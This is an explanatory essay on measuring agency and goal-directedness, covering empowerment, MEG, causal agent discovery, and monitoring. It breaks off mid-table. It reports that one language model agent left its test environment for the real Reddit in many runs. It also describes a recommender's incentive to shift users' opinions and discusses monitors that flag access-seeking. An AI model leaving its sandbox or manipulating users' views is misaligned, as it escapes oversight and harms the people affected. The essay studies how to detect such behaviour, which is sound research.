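Empowerment builds on mutual information, the amount that observing one quantity reveals about another. Suppose a robot tosses a fair coin to decide whether to switch a lamp on or off. If the lamp always obeys the switch, anyone who sees the lamp knows what the robot did, and the mutual information between the action and the lamp is 1 bit, the information in one coin toss. If the switch is broken, the lamp reveals nothing about the action and the mutual information is zero. In general,

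mutual information = entropy of the reading − entropy of the reading once the action is known

Entropy measures uncertainty. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability of each possible reading. Entropy is in bits if the logarithm is base 2 and in nats if it is natural, and 1 nat is about 1.44 bits.

Mutual information depends on how often the agent takes each action, so it partly reflects the agent's habits. To measure only what the actions make possible, Klyubin and colleagues take the highest mutual information that any set of action probabilities could produce. Information theorists call this maximum the channel capacity.

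An example from Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, shows why the maximum matters. An agent has 100 actions, of which 99 lead to state 1 and the last leads to state 2. If it chooses among them with equal probability, it reaches state 2 only once in 100 attempts, and

mutual information = −0.99 ln 0.99 − 0.01 ln 0.01 ≈ 0.056 nats

This suggests that the agent has almost no influence, although it can choose freely between two outcomes. If it takes the last action half the time, the mutual information rises to ln 2, or about 0.69 nats (1 bit), which is the capacity.

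A standard method, the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, finds the best probabilities by repeatedly shifting probability toward actions whose outcomes are unusual. Under equal probabilities, state 2 occurs 1 per cent of the time, so the algorithm multiplies the probability of the last action by 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100 and that of each other action by 1 ÷ 0.99. The last action then has a weight of 1, and the other 99 have a combined weight of 1. Rescaling gives each outcome a probability of one half, so in this example the algorithm finishes after one round.

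Analysts can look further ahead by treating each sequence of n actions as a single action and recording the sensor reading at the end. When the result of each sequence is certain, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different readings the agent can reach. The survey *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) describes a 10-by-10 maze in which empowerment over five steps ranges from 3.46 bits (11 reachable squares) to 5.52 bits (46 squares).

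The calculation requires knowing the effect of each action, which ordinary recordings may hide. In the house with Friedman's thermostat, for example, a naive estimate from recordings would put the furnace's influence over the indoor temperature near zero. Salge and colleagues therefore require the analyst to set the actions independently, or to rule out common causes and reverse influence. In *Keep Your Options Open*, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008) compare this to removing the agent's controller and studying the "empty shell" that remains. Empowerment is a property of the agent's body and surroundings, so two robots with the same body but opposite objectives have the same empowerment in the same situation.

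### One variable at a time

Klyubin and colleagues count only influence that the agent itself can perceive. A neurosurgeon might notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives any result, that ability adds nothing to the patient's empowerment.

An observer can calculate empowerment for one variable at a time by choosing which sensor readings to include. Salge and colleagues describe an agent that moves on a grid and can push a box in the middle. The agent's five-step empowerment is the same everywhere if it senses only its own position, but higher near the box if it also senses the box's position, because two routes to the same square may leave the box in different places. The agent can do the same things in both cases. Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, make the choice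 of variables explicit with a matrix that selects parts of the agent's state, such as a single angle.

An observer could calculate separately how much the delivery robot could influence the doors, the lift and the lights from each position in the building. If the robot cannot influence a variable from any position over any length of time, the observer can rule it out as one the robot steers toward.

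The starting state matters because averaging over starting states can hide a system's influence. Suppose a button turns a lamp on if it is off, and off if it is on. An observer who thinks both starting states are equally likely will calculate an empowerment of zero, since the lamp is as likely to be on after a press as after no press. An observer who knows the starting state will calculate 1 bit. *Why collective behaviours self-organize to criticality* points out that an agent also needs such context to use empowerment to guide its actions.

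The map also depends on how far ahead the observer looks. In the maze, an agent with 100 steps can reach any square from any other, so its empowerment is the same everywhere. For continuous quantities, such as an angle, the observer must assume some noise. Without it, the agent could encode unlimited information in the decimal places, and its empowerment could be infinite.

### Influence that a system doesn't use

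*Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2026) uses a related measure, effective empowerment, which depends on what an agent actually does. It is the mutual information between the agent's action and a later state, given the current state, averaged over the states the agent visits.

Neither measure shows what an agent wants. For example, if three robots pass a lamp, and each can set it to any of eight brightness levels and see the result, each has an empowerment of log₂ 8 = 3 bits over the brightness.

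| What the robot does | Empowerment | Effective empowerment | Preferred brightness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never touches the lamp | 3 bits | 0 bits | None |
| Sets a random level | 3 bits | 3 bits | None |
| Always sets level 5 | 3 bits | 0 bits | Level 5 |

The first robot has as much influence as possible over the brightness but ignores the brightness level. The second uses all of its influence but has no preferred level. Only the third has a preferred level, yet its effective empowerment is zero because its action is fully predictable and so carries no information. An ordinary thermostat also scores zero, because its response is certain once an observer knows everything the response depends on. To distinguish the third robot from the first, an observer would have to change the brightness and see whether the robot changes it back.

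### Estimates for language model agents

Song and colleagues developed effective empowerment into a way to evaluate language model agents, which carry out tasks by reading and writing text. The measure can be above zero for these agents because their choices are partly random and their goals differ between runs.

Counting states is difficult when many sentences can describe the same situation. The researchers' algorithm, EELMA, converts each text into a list of numbers, so that "the agent is at (1, 2)" and "located at x=1, y=2" should get similar lists. It then trains networks to pick the true later observation from a set that includes observations from other runs. One score uses only the current observation, and another also uses the action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much knowing the action helps predict what happens later.

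Song and colleagues first tested EELMA on text versions of a grid world and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, where they could also calculate effective empowerment directly. EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. When a language model paraphrased the descriptions, EELMA remained accurate in the grid world, but its average estimate for the puzzle fell to 0.025 bits, against a true value of 0.295.

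They then applied EELMA to four models from 2024 and 2025 on WebArena, a benchmark that uses working copies of websites. Effective empowerment correlated with performance at 0.83 to 0.94 in three of the four domains but showed no clear relationship with it in the fourth, online shopping. The researchers suggest that the agents could navigate the shop well enough but struggled to reason about prices. Across all 16 combinations of model and domain, the correlation was only 0.39, though simpler measures of variation in the agents' behaviour had even lower correlations, from −0.04 to 0.16.

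In τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, the correlation was 0.71, but it was based on only six combinations. On airline tasks, larger models had both higher effective empowerment and better results. On retail tasks the pattern reversed. All the models failed at least 93 per cent of these tasks, and the smaller ones made up many different invalid commands. Each command produced its own error message, so the actions carried a lot of information about what followed without achieving anything useful.

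Under several assumptions, including that rewards are spread evenly over all possible states, effective empowerment sets a lower bound on an agent's average reward. An agent with a high score should therefore do well on average across many goals, but the score doesn't indicate which goal the agent has.

EELMA can also flag individual actions. In a modified version of the shop's administration site, agents had to find a username and password and log in before they could do the assigned task. GPT-4o with a one-step memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. Entering valid login details scored 0.268 bits on average, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. (True mutual information can't be negative, so the second figure reflects estimation error.) Nobody had specified in advance that logging in was important, which suggests that EELMA could help a monitor notice when an agent gains access to something.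 But the agent needed to log in to do its task, so the high score is not evidence that it sought access for its own sake.

On the Reddit tasks, the model Qwen2.5-32B left the test environment in 43 of 106 runs, often for the real Reddit. This raised its estimated empowerment, although it was failing its tasks. A monitor would have good reason to flag these runs, but the model could have confused the test site with the real one. Song and colleagues note that high empowerment does not necessarily mean an agent seeks power.

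### Monitoring the link between actions and outcomes

Hafez, Reid and Nazeri (2026), in *The Informational Cost of Agency*, use mutual information to detect when something has disrupted an agent's interaction with its surroundings. Their measure, bipredictability, is

P = I(observation and action; next observation) ÷ [H(observation) + H(action) + H(next observation)]

where I is mutual information and H is entropy. Unlike empowerment, it describes the link between actions and outcomes as the agent behaves, and it can be calculated from a recording without access to the policy or reward.

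The researchers trained 21 policies to make a simulated two-legged robot run, then stopped training and disturbed each policy in eight ways. They added noise to its actions at three strengths and to its observations at two, pushed the robot with two forces, and increased gravity by 10 per cent. The monitor tracked P, two measures of unpredictability and the difference between those two. It raised an alarm when any of the four moved more than three standard deviations from its earlier average.

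The monitor detected 89.3 per cent of the 168 disturbances, while the same rule applied to the reward detected 44.0 per cent. The monitor's median delay was 42 measurement windows, or about 2,100 time steps, compared with 184 windows for the reward. Some of the monitor's advantage came from having four measures that could each raise an alarm, since each measure alone detected between 69 and 73 per cent.

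Hafez and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separately test for false alarms. These could be common, because each disturbance was followed by about 120 non-overlapping windows. If an undisturbed agent's readings were independent and normally distributed, a single measure would cross the threshold at least once in about 28 per cent of trials, and using four measures would raise that figure. The real detection rates for both the monitor and the reward may therefore be well below the reported ones.

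The undisturbed agents had an average P of 0.33, while a double pendulum with no controller had about 0.48, close to the theoretical maximum of 0.5. Hafez and colleagues say the agents' P is lower because their actions depend on their observations. But a low P doesn't show that a system is an agent. If the observation, action and next observation each have an entropy of 3 bits, and the observation determines the other two, then P is 3 ÷ 9, or one third, even if the supposed action is only a gauge that copies the observation.

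An alarm shows that the link has changed, but not which outcome the agent was trying to bring about. An observer who has only recordings could still use alarms to find natural disturbances whose effects are worth examining.

### When the aim is to keep options open

A system's objective might also be empowerment itself. Klyubin and colleagues noticed that sugar for a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee and money for a person all increase the number of things each can do. Salge and colleagues describe the hypothesis that organisms without a specific goal behave as if they were maximising their empowerment, though they don't consider it established.

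A system that seeks empowerment can appear to have a much more specific objective. Jung and colleagues found that an agent that always moves towards higher empowerment will balance a pole upright from a wide range of starting positions, without being given that goal. An observer who pushed the pole would see it return and correctly conclude that the agent controls its angle. But the angle is instrumental, since the agent keeps the pole upright only because that gives it more options.

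Jung and colleagues also calculated empowerment for a simulated taxi on a 5-by-5 grid. Empowerment rises where a passenger is waiting, because picking up the passenger gives the taxi something new to do. Once the passenger is in the car, it rises at the destination for the same reason. A taxi that moved toward higher empowerment could therefore look as if its objective were to deliver passengers.

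An experimenter could distinguish the two objectives by changing which places offer options. Salge and colleagues note that an empowerment maximiser will not seek out a goal state that offers few options. If the taxi could never leave the destination, a taxi whose only objective was to deliver passengers would still go there, while an empowerment maximiser would avoid it. The maximiser should also move toward a movable box unrelated to passengers, and stop doing so if the experimenter blocked its view of the box.

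Keeping options open is weaker evidence, because options are useful for many goals. The delivery robot keeps its battery charged, but it should use up the charge if an important delivery requires it. An empowerment maximiser would have no such reason to give up its options. Its preference for options may not show in its behaviour if it can reach every state within the time it considers, because all states then offer the same number of options.

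Other agents can make the objective harder to recognise. Shah and colleagues simulated two motorised pendulums joined by an elastic tendon, each maximising its empowerment, or influence over its own angle. When one motor was much stronger, that pendulum tended to stand upright and hold the other back. Both had the same kind of objective, but an observer judging by results would probably have attributed it only to the stronger one. When the right pendulum instead maximised the left one's empowerment, the left could stand upright even though its motor was too weak to do this alone.

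In another simulation, built-in dynamics turned each of 125 agents in a flock towards the direction its neighbours were travelling. Without further control, the agents all ended up travelling the same way, and each lost much of its influence over its own direction. When each agent maximised that influence, the flock split into two streams moving in opposite directions. Neither direction was part of the agents' objective, though an observer might conclude that they preferred those two.

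## Which objective best accounts for what a system does?

A taxi that always drives to its passengers' destinations may have the objective of delivering them, or it may be preserving its future options. An observer can compare these explanations by predicting what the taxi would do under each and checking which prediction best matches its behavior.

### Inferring a reward from behaviour

Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. The observer needs to know what each action leads to, and has to assume something about how reliably the agent picks good actions. A common assumption is that

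probability of an action is proportional to e^(β × value of the action)

where the value is the total reward the agent can expect after taking the action. The rationality parameter, β, measures how consistently the agent prefers better actions. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and at very high β it almost always takes the best action.

Suppose the delivery robot takes a two-minute corridor past a charging point on 90 per cent of its trips, and a one-minute corridor on the rest. With β = 1, the long corridor's total reward must be ln(0.9 ÷ 0.1) ≈ 2.2 higher than the short one's. A reward of 3.2 for passing the charging point and a penalty of 1 per minute would explain this, but so would a reward of 4.2 and a penalty of 2 per minute. To choose between these explanations, the observer could make the long corridor take a minute longer. The robot should then use it on 77 per cent of trips under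 the first explanation and 55 per cent under the second.

Inverse reinforcement learning returns a reward even for systems that have no objective. For a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, it would find a reward for being at the bottom.

### Agents and devices

In the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view, we are justified in attributing goals to a system to the extent that doing so helps us predict what it does. He called this approach the intentional stance, in which we treat the system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. We can also take the physical stance and predict the system's behaviour from its construction and the laws of physics.

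*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Newtonian physics describes a falling stone better than a goal does, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. A goal better describes the network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo, because "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot, while a mechanical description would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary weights.

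Orseau and colleagues turned this comparison into a calculation. A device description maps inputs directly to outputs. An agent description specifies a goal and assumes that the system usually takes the best action towards it. If the observer considers both kinds equally likely at the start, Bayes' rule gives

probability that the system is an agent = A ÷ (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed actions averaged over all the agent descriptions, and D is the same average over the device descriptions.

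They tried this on a triangle moving around a grid with four coloured balloons. If the triangle was a device, it could react only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which gives 24 combinations. If it was an agent, it headed for one of the four balloons, with an unknown error rate. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of each probability, so lower numbers mean a better fit.

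| Behaviour | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| Reaches a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
| Makes 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device, but only narrowly |

For the triangle that went straight to a balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as likely as the device description.

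The result depends on which descriptions the observer allows. In another trial, the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned back for another. It scored 64.5 as a device and 92.1 as an agent with a single goal, so the device description won. When Orseau and colleagues allowed agents to change goals, the agent score improved to 30.3 and the agent description won. Similarly, a triangle whose goal was to avoid walls could look like a device, because all four goals on the list were balloons.

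Simple motion can also look like pursuit of a goal. Suppose a wind-up toy rolls 20 steps down a corridor, with one balloon at the far end and three behind it. Under the formulas in *Agents and Devices*, these moves have a probability of about 1 in 84 given the agent descriptions and about 1 in 1,771 given the device descriptions. The odds therefore favor calling the toy an agent by about 21 to 1. The agent descriptions fit better because one of only four goals lies straight ahead, while very few of the possible devices always go straight.

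Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, object that this approach considers only what a system actually does. A rock may be the perfect size to block a pipe, which makes its behaviour ideal for stopping the water, but only by accident. They also point out that if a system makes just one choice between two options, its behaviour is already so simple that referring to a goal can't simplify the description.

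### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, give a system a continuous score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), instead of classifying it as an agent or a device. In their main example, a mouse stands between two squares. Cheese appears on the left or right square with equal probability, and the mouse sees where it is and moves left or right. Calculating the score takes four steps.

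1. Draw a causal model. Here, the cheese's location influences the mouse's move, and the two together determine whether the mouse gets the cheese.
2. Treat the move as a decision and propose a utility function, such as +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.
3. For each average utility that a mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. This policy assumes nothing about the mouse beyond how successful it is, so the comparison also covers agents that pursue a goal badly.
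4. Choose whichever of these policies best predicts the mouse's actual moves, and compare its predictions with random guessing.

For a single decision, the policies in the third step have the exponential form given above, so the fourth step amounts to finding the best β. The score is then

MEG = highest average, over all β, of [ln(predicted probability of the action taken) − ln(1 ÷ number of possible actions)]

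The average covers the situations the agent meets and the actions it takes in them. If the agent makes several decisions, their contributions add up.

Suppose the mouse moves towards the cheese with probability 0.8. The best β is ln 2, which makes a move towards the cheese four times as likely as a move away, giving a probability of exactly 0.8. The average log probability of the mouse's moves is 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin toss, so the score is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19 nats. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores zero.

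MacDermott and colleagues interpret the score as the amount of evidence that the agent is pursuing the goal rather than acting randomly. Over 20 moves, the mouse that is right 80 per cent of the time would typically provide 3.9 nats of evidence, or odds of about 47 to 1. For a mouse that was right all 20 times, the odds would be about a million to 1.

The score is zero for any utility the decision can't affect. Multiplying all the utilities by the same number doesn't change the score, because β adjusts to compensate. This isn't true of the standard model from inverse reinforcement learning, which fixes β at 1. For a mouse that always gets the cheese, doubling the utilities would improve that model's average log probability from −0.13 to −0.018, although neither the mouse nor its preferences have changed.

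Less intuitively, a mouse that moves away from the cheese 80 per cent of the time also scores 0.19 for the utility that rewards cheese, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could give the score a minus sign in such cases.

### Scoring a variable without knowing the preference

An observer who doesn't know the objective can instead name a target variable, without assuming what the system prefers about it. MEG is then the highest score that any utility function of that variable achieves. If the target is whether the mouse gets the cheese, there are effectively three possibilities: the mouse wants the cheese, wants to avoid it, or doesn't care.

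This lets an observer compare variables. For the mouse that always gets the cheese, the cheese scores 0.69. The square the mouse ends up in scores zero, because the mouse goes left half the time and a preference for either square wouldn't help predict when. Inverse reinforcement learning finds the reward that fits best, while MEG measures how much that reward helps with prediction, so an observer can also find that none of the rewards helps.

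When an agent makes many decisions in a row, the computer works backwards from the last one to calculate the value of each action. It then raises β if the real policy earns more utility than the predicted one and lowers β if the real policy earns less. If the utility function is unknown, a neural network can represent it, and the computer adjusts the network's weights along with β. This search may not find the best utility function, so the result is only a lower bound on the true score.

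### The CliffWorld experiments

MacDermott and colleagues tested the method in CliffWorld, a grid 4 squares high and 10 wide. The agent starts in the top left corner and has to reach the top right without stepping on the cliff that runs along the top row between them. On each move, wind carries the agent an extra square upwards with probability 0.3. The reward is 10 for the goal, −10 for the cliff and −1 elsewhere.

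One experiment scored policies that acted randomly a certain share of the time and otherwise took the best action. Another scored optimal policies as the goal was extended from one square to four. Both experiments calculated each score for the environment's own reward and for the best utility function a neural network found.

| Policy | Score for the environment's reward | Score for the best utility found |
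|---|---|---|
| 10 per cent random | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 30 per cent random | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 50 per cent random | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 70 per cent random | 0.003 | 0.10 |
| Optimal, goal of 1 square | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| Optimal, goal of 2 squares | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| Optimal, goal of 3 squares | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| Optimal, goal of 4 squares | 18.9 | 35.4 |

Both scores fell towards zero as the policies became more random, as expected. The policy that was 10 per cent random took the best action for the environment's reward most of the time, yet that reward scored only 2.4, while another utility function scored 26.1. This is probably because serious mistakes are much rarer than minor ones under the exponential model, whereas this policy was just as likely to make a random move beside the cliff as anywhere else. The utility function that best predicts a policy may therefore not be the one that produced it.

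Enlarging the goal region lowered the score for the true reward. MacDermott and colleagues explain that when more policies do well on a goal, doing well is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. The best utility function found kept a high score because the optimal policy always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked like a policy for reaching only those squares. An observer who trusted the highest score would have reported too narrow an objective.

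The row for a goal of one square shows the limits of the search. A network that could represent any preference between squares should do at least as well as the true reward, but it averaged 34.3, while the true reward averaged 37.8.

### Means that look like ends

MacDermott and colleagues also prove a theorem about what they call pseudo-terminal goals. It concerns variables that lie between an agent's decisions and its target. Such a variable screens off the target if, once an observer knows its value, learning the decisions provides no further information about the target. The theorem states that

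if S screens off the target T from the decisions, then MEG for S ≥ MEG for T

For example, suppose the delivery robot can leave a parcel at dock A, from which it reaches the customer with probability 0.9, or at dock B, from which the probability is 0.2. The robot gets a utility of 1 if the parcel arrives and 0 otherwise. Suppose a second robot's utility depends only on the dock, with 0.9 for dock A and 0.2 for dock B. Every policy has the same average utility for both robots, so the two objectives lead to the same predictions. The proof generalizes this by assigning each value of S the average utility of the outcomes that follow from it, so any prediction based on T can also come from a preference about S.

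The intermediate variable can even score higher than the real objective. Suppose there is also a dock C that is just as good as A, but the robot always uses A. A preference for the parcel's arrival doesn't favor A over C, so at best it predicts each with probability one half and scores ln(3 ÷ 2) ≈ 0.41. A preference for dock A predicts every choice and scores ln 3 ≈ 1.10. If the robot's only objective is for parcels to arrive and it uses A out of habit, an observer who picks the highest-scoring variable will wrongly conclude that its objective is to use A.

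The same reasoning applies to a system's actions. If the utility function is flexible enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for pursuing its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very insightful.

The theorem also implies that an agent with an objective for next week must look at least as goal-directed towards the events tomorrow that screen off its decisions from that objective as towards the objective itself. An observer therefore doesn't have to wait a week for evidence of goal-directedness, but can't tell from that evidence whether the agent cares about tomorrow or next week.

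A means is easier to separate from an end when the agent needs different means in different circumstances. If dock A served some customers and dock B others, a robot whose objective was to get parcels delivered would switch between them, and the dock alone would no longer predict its choices well. The dock would also no longer screen off the parcel's arrival, because arrival would also depend on the customer. This is why the mouse's square scored zero while the cheese scored 0.69. But if the robot has only served customers near dock A, the records can't separate the two objectives, and someone has to change what the docks do to tell them apart.

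### What the scores leave out

MacDermott and colleagues list several other limits. To calculate MEG, the observer must be able to run other policies in the environment, so recordings of the agent are not enough. The calculation may be impractical for large problems. The score also depends on which variables the observer chooses and how finely the observer divides them. If the real target isn't among those variables, a strongly goal-directed policy may get a low score. A low score therefore shows only that the chosen variables provide little evidence of goal-directedness.

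MEG also depends only on behaviour in the situations the agent encounters. Two policies that differ only in their first move can get very different scores if that move leads them into different parts of the environment. A goal may also predict behaviour well in one set of situations simply because it is correlated with the real goal. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that examining behaviour under interventions could expose such spurious goals, but they leave this to future work. They also hope to apply the score to utility functions that depend on a network's internal activity.

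Other measures avoid some of these problems by not looking for a particular goal. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (Xu and Rivera, 2024) compares two ways a policy might have arisen. Someone could have picked it at random from all policies, or picked a reward at random and then a policy that was nearly optimal for it. The ratio of the two probabilities measures goal-directedness, so it can suggest that a policy has some objective but not which one. In 10,000 randomly generated environments with 10 states and 4 actions, the most useful clue was whether the policy stayed where it was, which goal-directed policies did less often.

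*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) compares a model's performance on a task with what it could achieve by fully using its abilities. This helps because weak ability can look like a weak goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, an agent's moves became less optimal as the grids grew larger and more obstructed. But this comparison requires the observer to know the task already. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more broadly that no measure of goal-directedness can be objective.

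### Changing what actions lead to

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different consequences. A firm that sets prices to maximise profit would choose different prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock in a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if someone widened the pipe.

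Their example is another mouse between two squares, this time on ice. With probability 0.75 the mouse moves the way it chooses, and otherwise it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9, and the mouse has to choose without seeing it. Choosing right gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. An experimenter can change the probability of slipping or the probability that the cheese is on the right, and let the mouse learn the new conditions.

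| Chance of moving as chosen | Chance that the cheese is on the right | Better choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | Right |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | Left |
| 0.25 | 0.1 | Right |

A mouse that simply liked going right would choose right in every row. In the first row, a cheese-seeking mouse would make the same choice.

To describe these experiments, Kenton and colleagues pair each ordinary variable with a mechanism variable, which determines how the ordinary variable depends on the others. The mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule, the mechanism for its position is how slippery the ice is, and the mechanism for the outcome is how often the cheese is on each side. Pushing the mouse to the left on one trial changes an ordinary variable, while making the ice more slippery for every trial changes a mechanism and gives the mouse a chance to adapt.

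### Labelling decisions and utilities

The experimenter can then work out what the mouse cares about in four steps.

1. Change one variable or mechanism at a time while holding the rest fixed, and record what responds. The mouse's decision rule responds to both the slipperiness of the ice and the location of the cheese.
2. Take each variable whose mechanism affects the decision rule, and cut the variable off from its effects. For example, give the mouse cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If the mouse no longer adapts to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means of getting cheese.
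3. Cut the decision off from its own effects, for instance by carrying the mouse to a random square whatever it chooses. If the decision rule still responds to the location of the cheese, the mouse isn't responding for the sake of the consequences.
4. If a response survives the second step and disappears in the third, label the responding variable a decision and the variable it responds to a utility.

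For the mouse, the choice is a decision variable and getting the cheese is a utility variable. The mouse's position is neither, although the mouse steers toward it.

This procedure can separate means from ends where MEG can't. In the docks example, an experimenter could arrange for every parcel to arrive wherever the robot leaves it, and then change which corridor leads to dock A. The robot would have reason to change its route if its objective were to get parcels to dock A, but not if its objective were only for them to arrive. The test works only if the robot has information about both changes.

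Kenton and colleagues prove that the labels are correct if five assumptions hold. Among other things, agents must respond optimally to every change and must not switch between equally good policies for no reason. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds the real decisions but may also report false ones. One assumption rules out agents that share an objective. If a person and a robot have the same utility, the procedure labels them as a single agent. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond, 2026) examines when it makes sense to treat a group as a single agent.

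The labels also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. Kenton and colleagues give the example of a designer whose blueprint determines how a thermometer is built, and therefore whether its readings are correct. With all three variables in the model, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the utility. If the experimenter leaves out the readings, the thermometer becomes the utility. When the real objective is missing, the procedure instead labels the variables that directly affect it as utilities, so the experimenter can identify a variable as a means only if the model also includes the end it serves.

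The procedure in its basic form is also impractical for large systems. With ten ordinary variables and ten mechanisms, each with two settings, the first step could require nearly 100 million comparisons. Kenton and colleagues note that more efficient search methods exist. MacDermott and colleagues, two of whom also worked on *Discovering Agents*, describe the procedure as theoretical. They also object that nothing determines which variables count as mechanisms. The same causal model can be written with or without mechanisms, and the procedure finds an agent only in the version with them.

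### Variables an agent has reason to control

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, work in the opposite direction, from a known objective to the variables an agent would have reason to control. In their definition, an agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if the agent can affect its utility through that variable. To check this, suppose the agent follows an optimal policy, but this one variable takes the value it would have had under a different decision. The incentive exists if this changes the expected utility under every optimal policy.

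A system can have an incentive to control a variable only if the causal diagram has a path of arrows from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. Everitt and colleagues apply this to a system that recommends posts and earns utility from clicks. The posts influence the user's opinions, which influence the clicks, so the system may have an incentive to change those opinions. It would also benefit if it could change the opinions the user started with, but it has no incentive to control them because its posts can't affect the past.

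The thermostat's heater dries the air as a side effect, but a controller whose objective depends only on temperature has no incentive to control humidity. So if a system works to maintain a variable that a proposed objective gives it no reason to control, that objective is probably wrong or incomplete.

The diagram has to be correct, however. Everitt and colleagues suggested rewarding the recommender for clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original opinions, which removes the path through the user's changed opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that designers usually train such models on past clicks, so a change in how people react to posts would change the model's predictions and therefore the recommender's policy. By their definition, the system could still be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way, although the original diagram shows no such path.

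### Thermostats, frozen policies and conversations

Kenton and colleagues conclude that a thermostat alone isn't an agent, because it doesn't adapt when someone swaps its heater for a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

The other methods give different answers. Powers's test would show that the thermostat controls the temperature when it has a heater. MEG would give it the maximum score with either a heater or a cooler, at least in a simple model that considers only whether each switch brings the room closer to 20 degrees. The thermostat always makes the better choice with the heater and the worse one with the cooler, but MEG's score is unsigned, so it rates both as equally goal-directed.

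Kenton and colleagues reach the same conclusion about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. Once training stops, the policy is frozen and generally won't adapt if its actions start having different effects. Retraining it in the changed environment would produce a different policy, so they count the policy and its training process together as an agent. They see this as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

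The verdict is reasonable as a definition of agency, but it makes emergent objectives hard to find. In the maze where the cheese was always in the corner, moving the cheese and retraining would produce a policy that goes to the new location. This would show that training selects for reaching the cheese, which the designers already knew. The original policy may still go to the corner. Studying it together with its training would give the wrong objective, and studying it alone would suggest that it isn't an agent.

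This is difficult partly because a frozen policy can still respond to what it observes. If the delivery robot reads a map at the entrance of each building, its route changes with the layout while its weights stay the same. An experimenter who treats the map as an observation will conclude that the policy is fixed, while one who leaves out the map and looks only at how the robot's routes depend on the building will conclude that the policy adapts. A reader commenting on the online summary of *Discovering Agents* raised a related objection, that there is no clear boundary between ordinary variables and mechanisms because agents that can reflect on their plans may change their policy after a single event.

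Language models make this boundary especially hard to draw. Their weights usually don't change during a conversation, but their input includes everything earlier in the conversation. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues note in *Agency from a causal perspective* that people can teach them some things in the prompt. They propose measuring how quickly and effectively a system adapts to changes on different timescales. A model could then count as adapting when judged by its behaviour over a conversation, but not when judged by its weights.

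An experimenter could apply Kenton's procedure on that shorter timescale. Suppose a language model controls a door through two commands, and the experimenter swaps their effects halfway through the conversation. A model that only repeats a habit will now close the door when it used to open it, like the thermostat with the cooler. A model that switches commands to keep the door open has adapted to the change. The experimenter could then make the door irrelevant to the model's task and swap the effects again, to see whether the model still switches commands to keep the door open.

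If the model doesn't adapt, it may not have detected the swap, so it needs to see the results of its commands. This is better than announcing the swap, because the model might treat an announcement as an instruction to keep the door open. Even then, the experiment would show only what the model pursues in that conversation, which could be an objective it acquired in training or a task it was given a few lines earlier.

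## What happens when trained policies are disturbed?

An experimenter can test a trained policy in ways that are impossible with an animal. They can repeatedly reset a simulator to exactly the same state and run the same moment with and without a disturbance. They can also measure, rather than estimate, what the disturbance would do if nothing opposed it.

### Comparing a live policy with a replay

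The experimenter first records the policy's actions during an undisturbed run. They then reset the simulator, apply a disturbance and replay the recorded actions, which can't react to it. Finally, they reset the simulator, apply the same disturbance and let the policy choose actions live. If a variable stays much closer to its undisturbed course with the live policy than with the replay, the policy's reactions are counteracting the disturbance's effect on that variable.

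Suppose a policy drives a cart left and right, and a pole hinged to its top stays upright. The cart also carries a springy aerial, too light to affect its motion. An observer who doesn't know the objective lists three candidate variables, disturbs each separately, and measures how far that variable ends up from its value in the undisturbed run.

| Candidate variable | Disturbance | Measured after | Deviation with the replay | Deviation with the live policy |
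|---|---|---|---|---|
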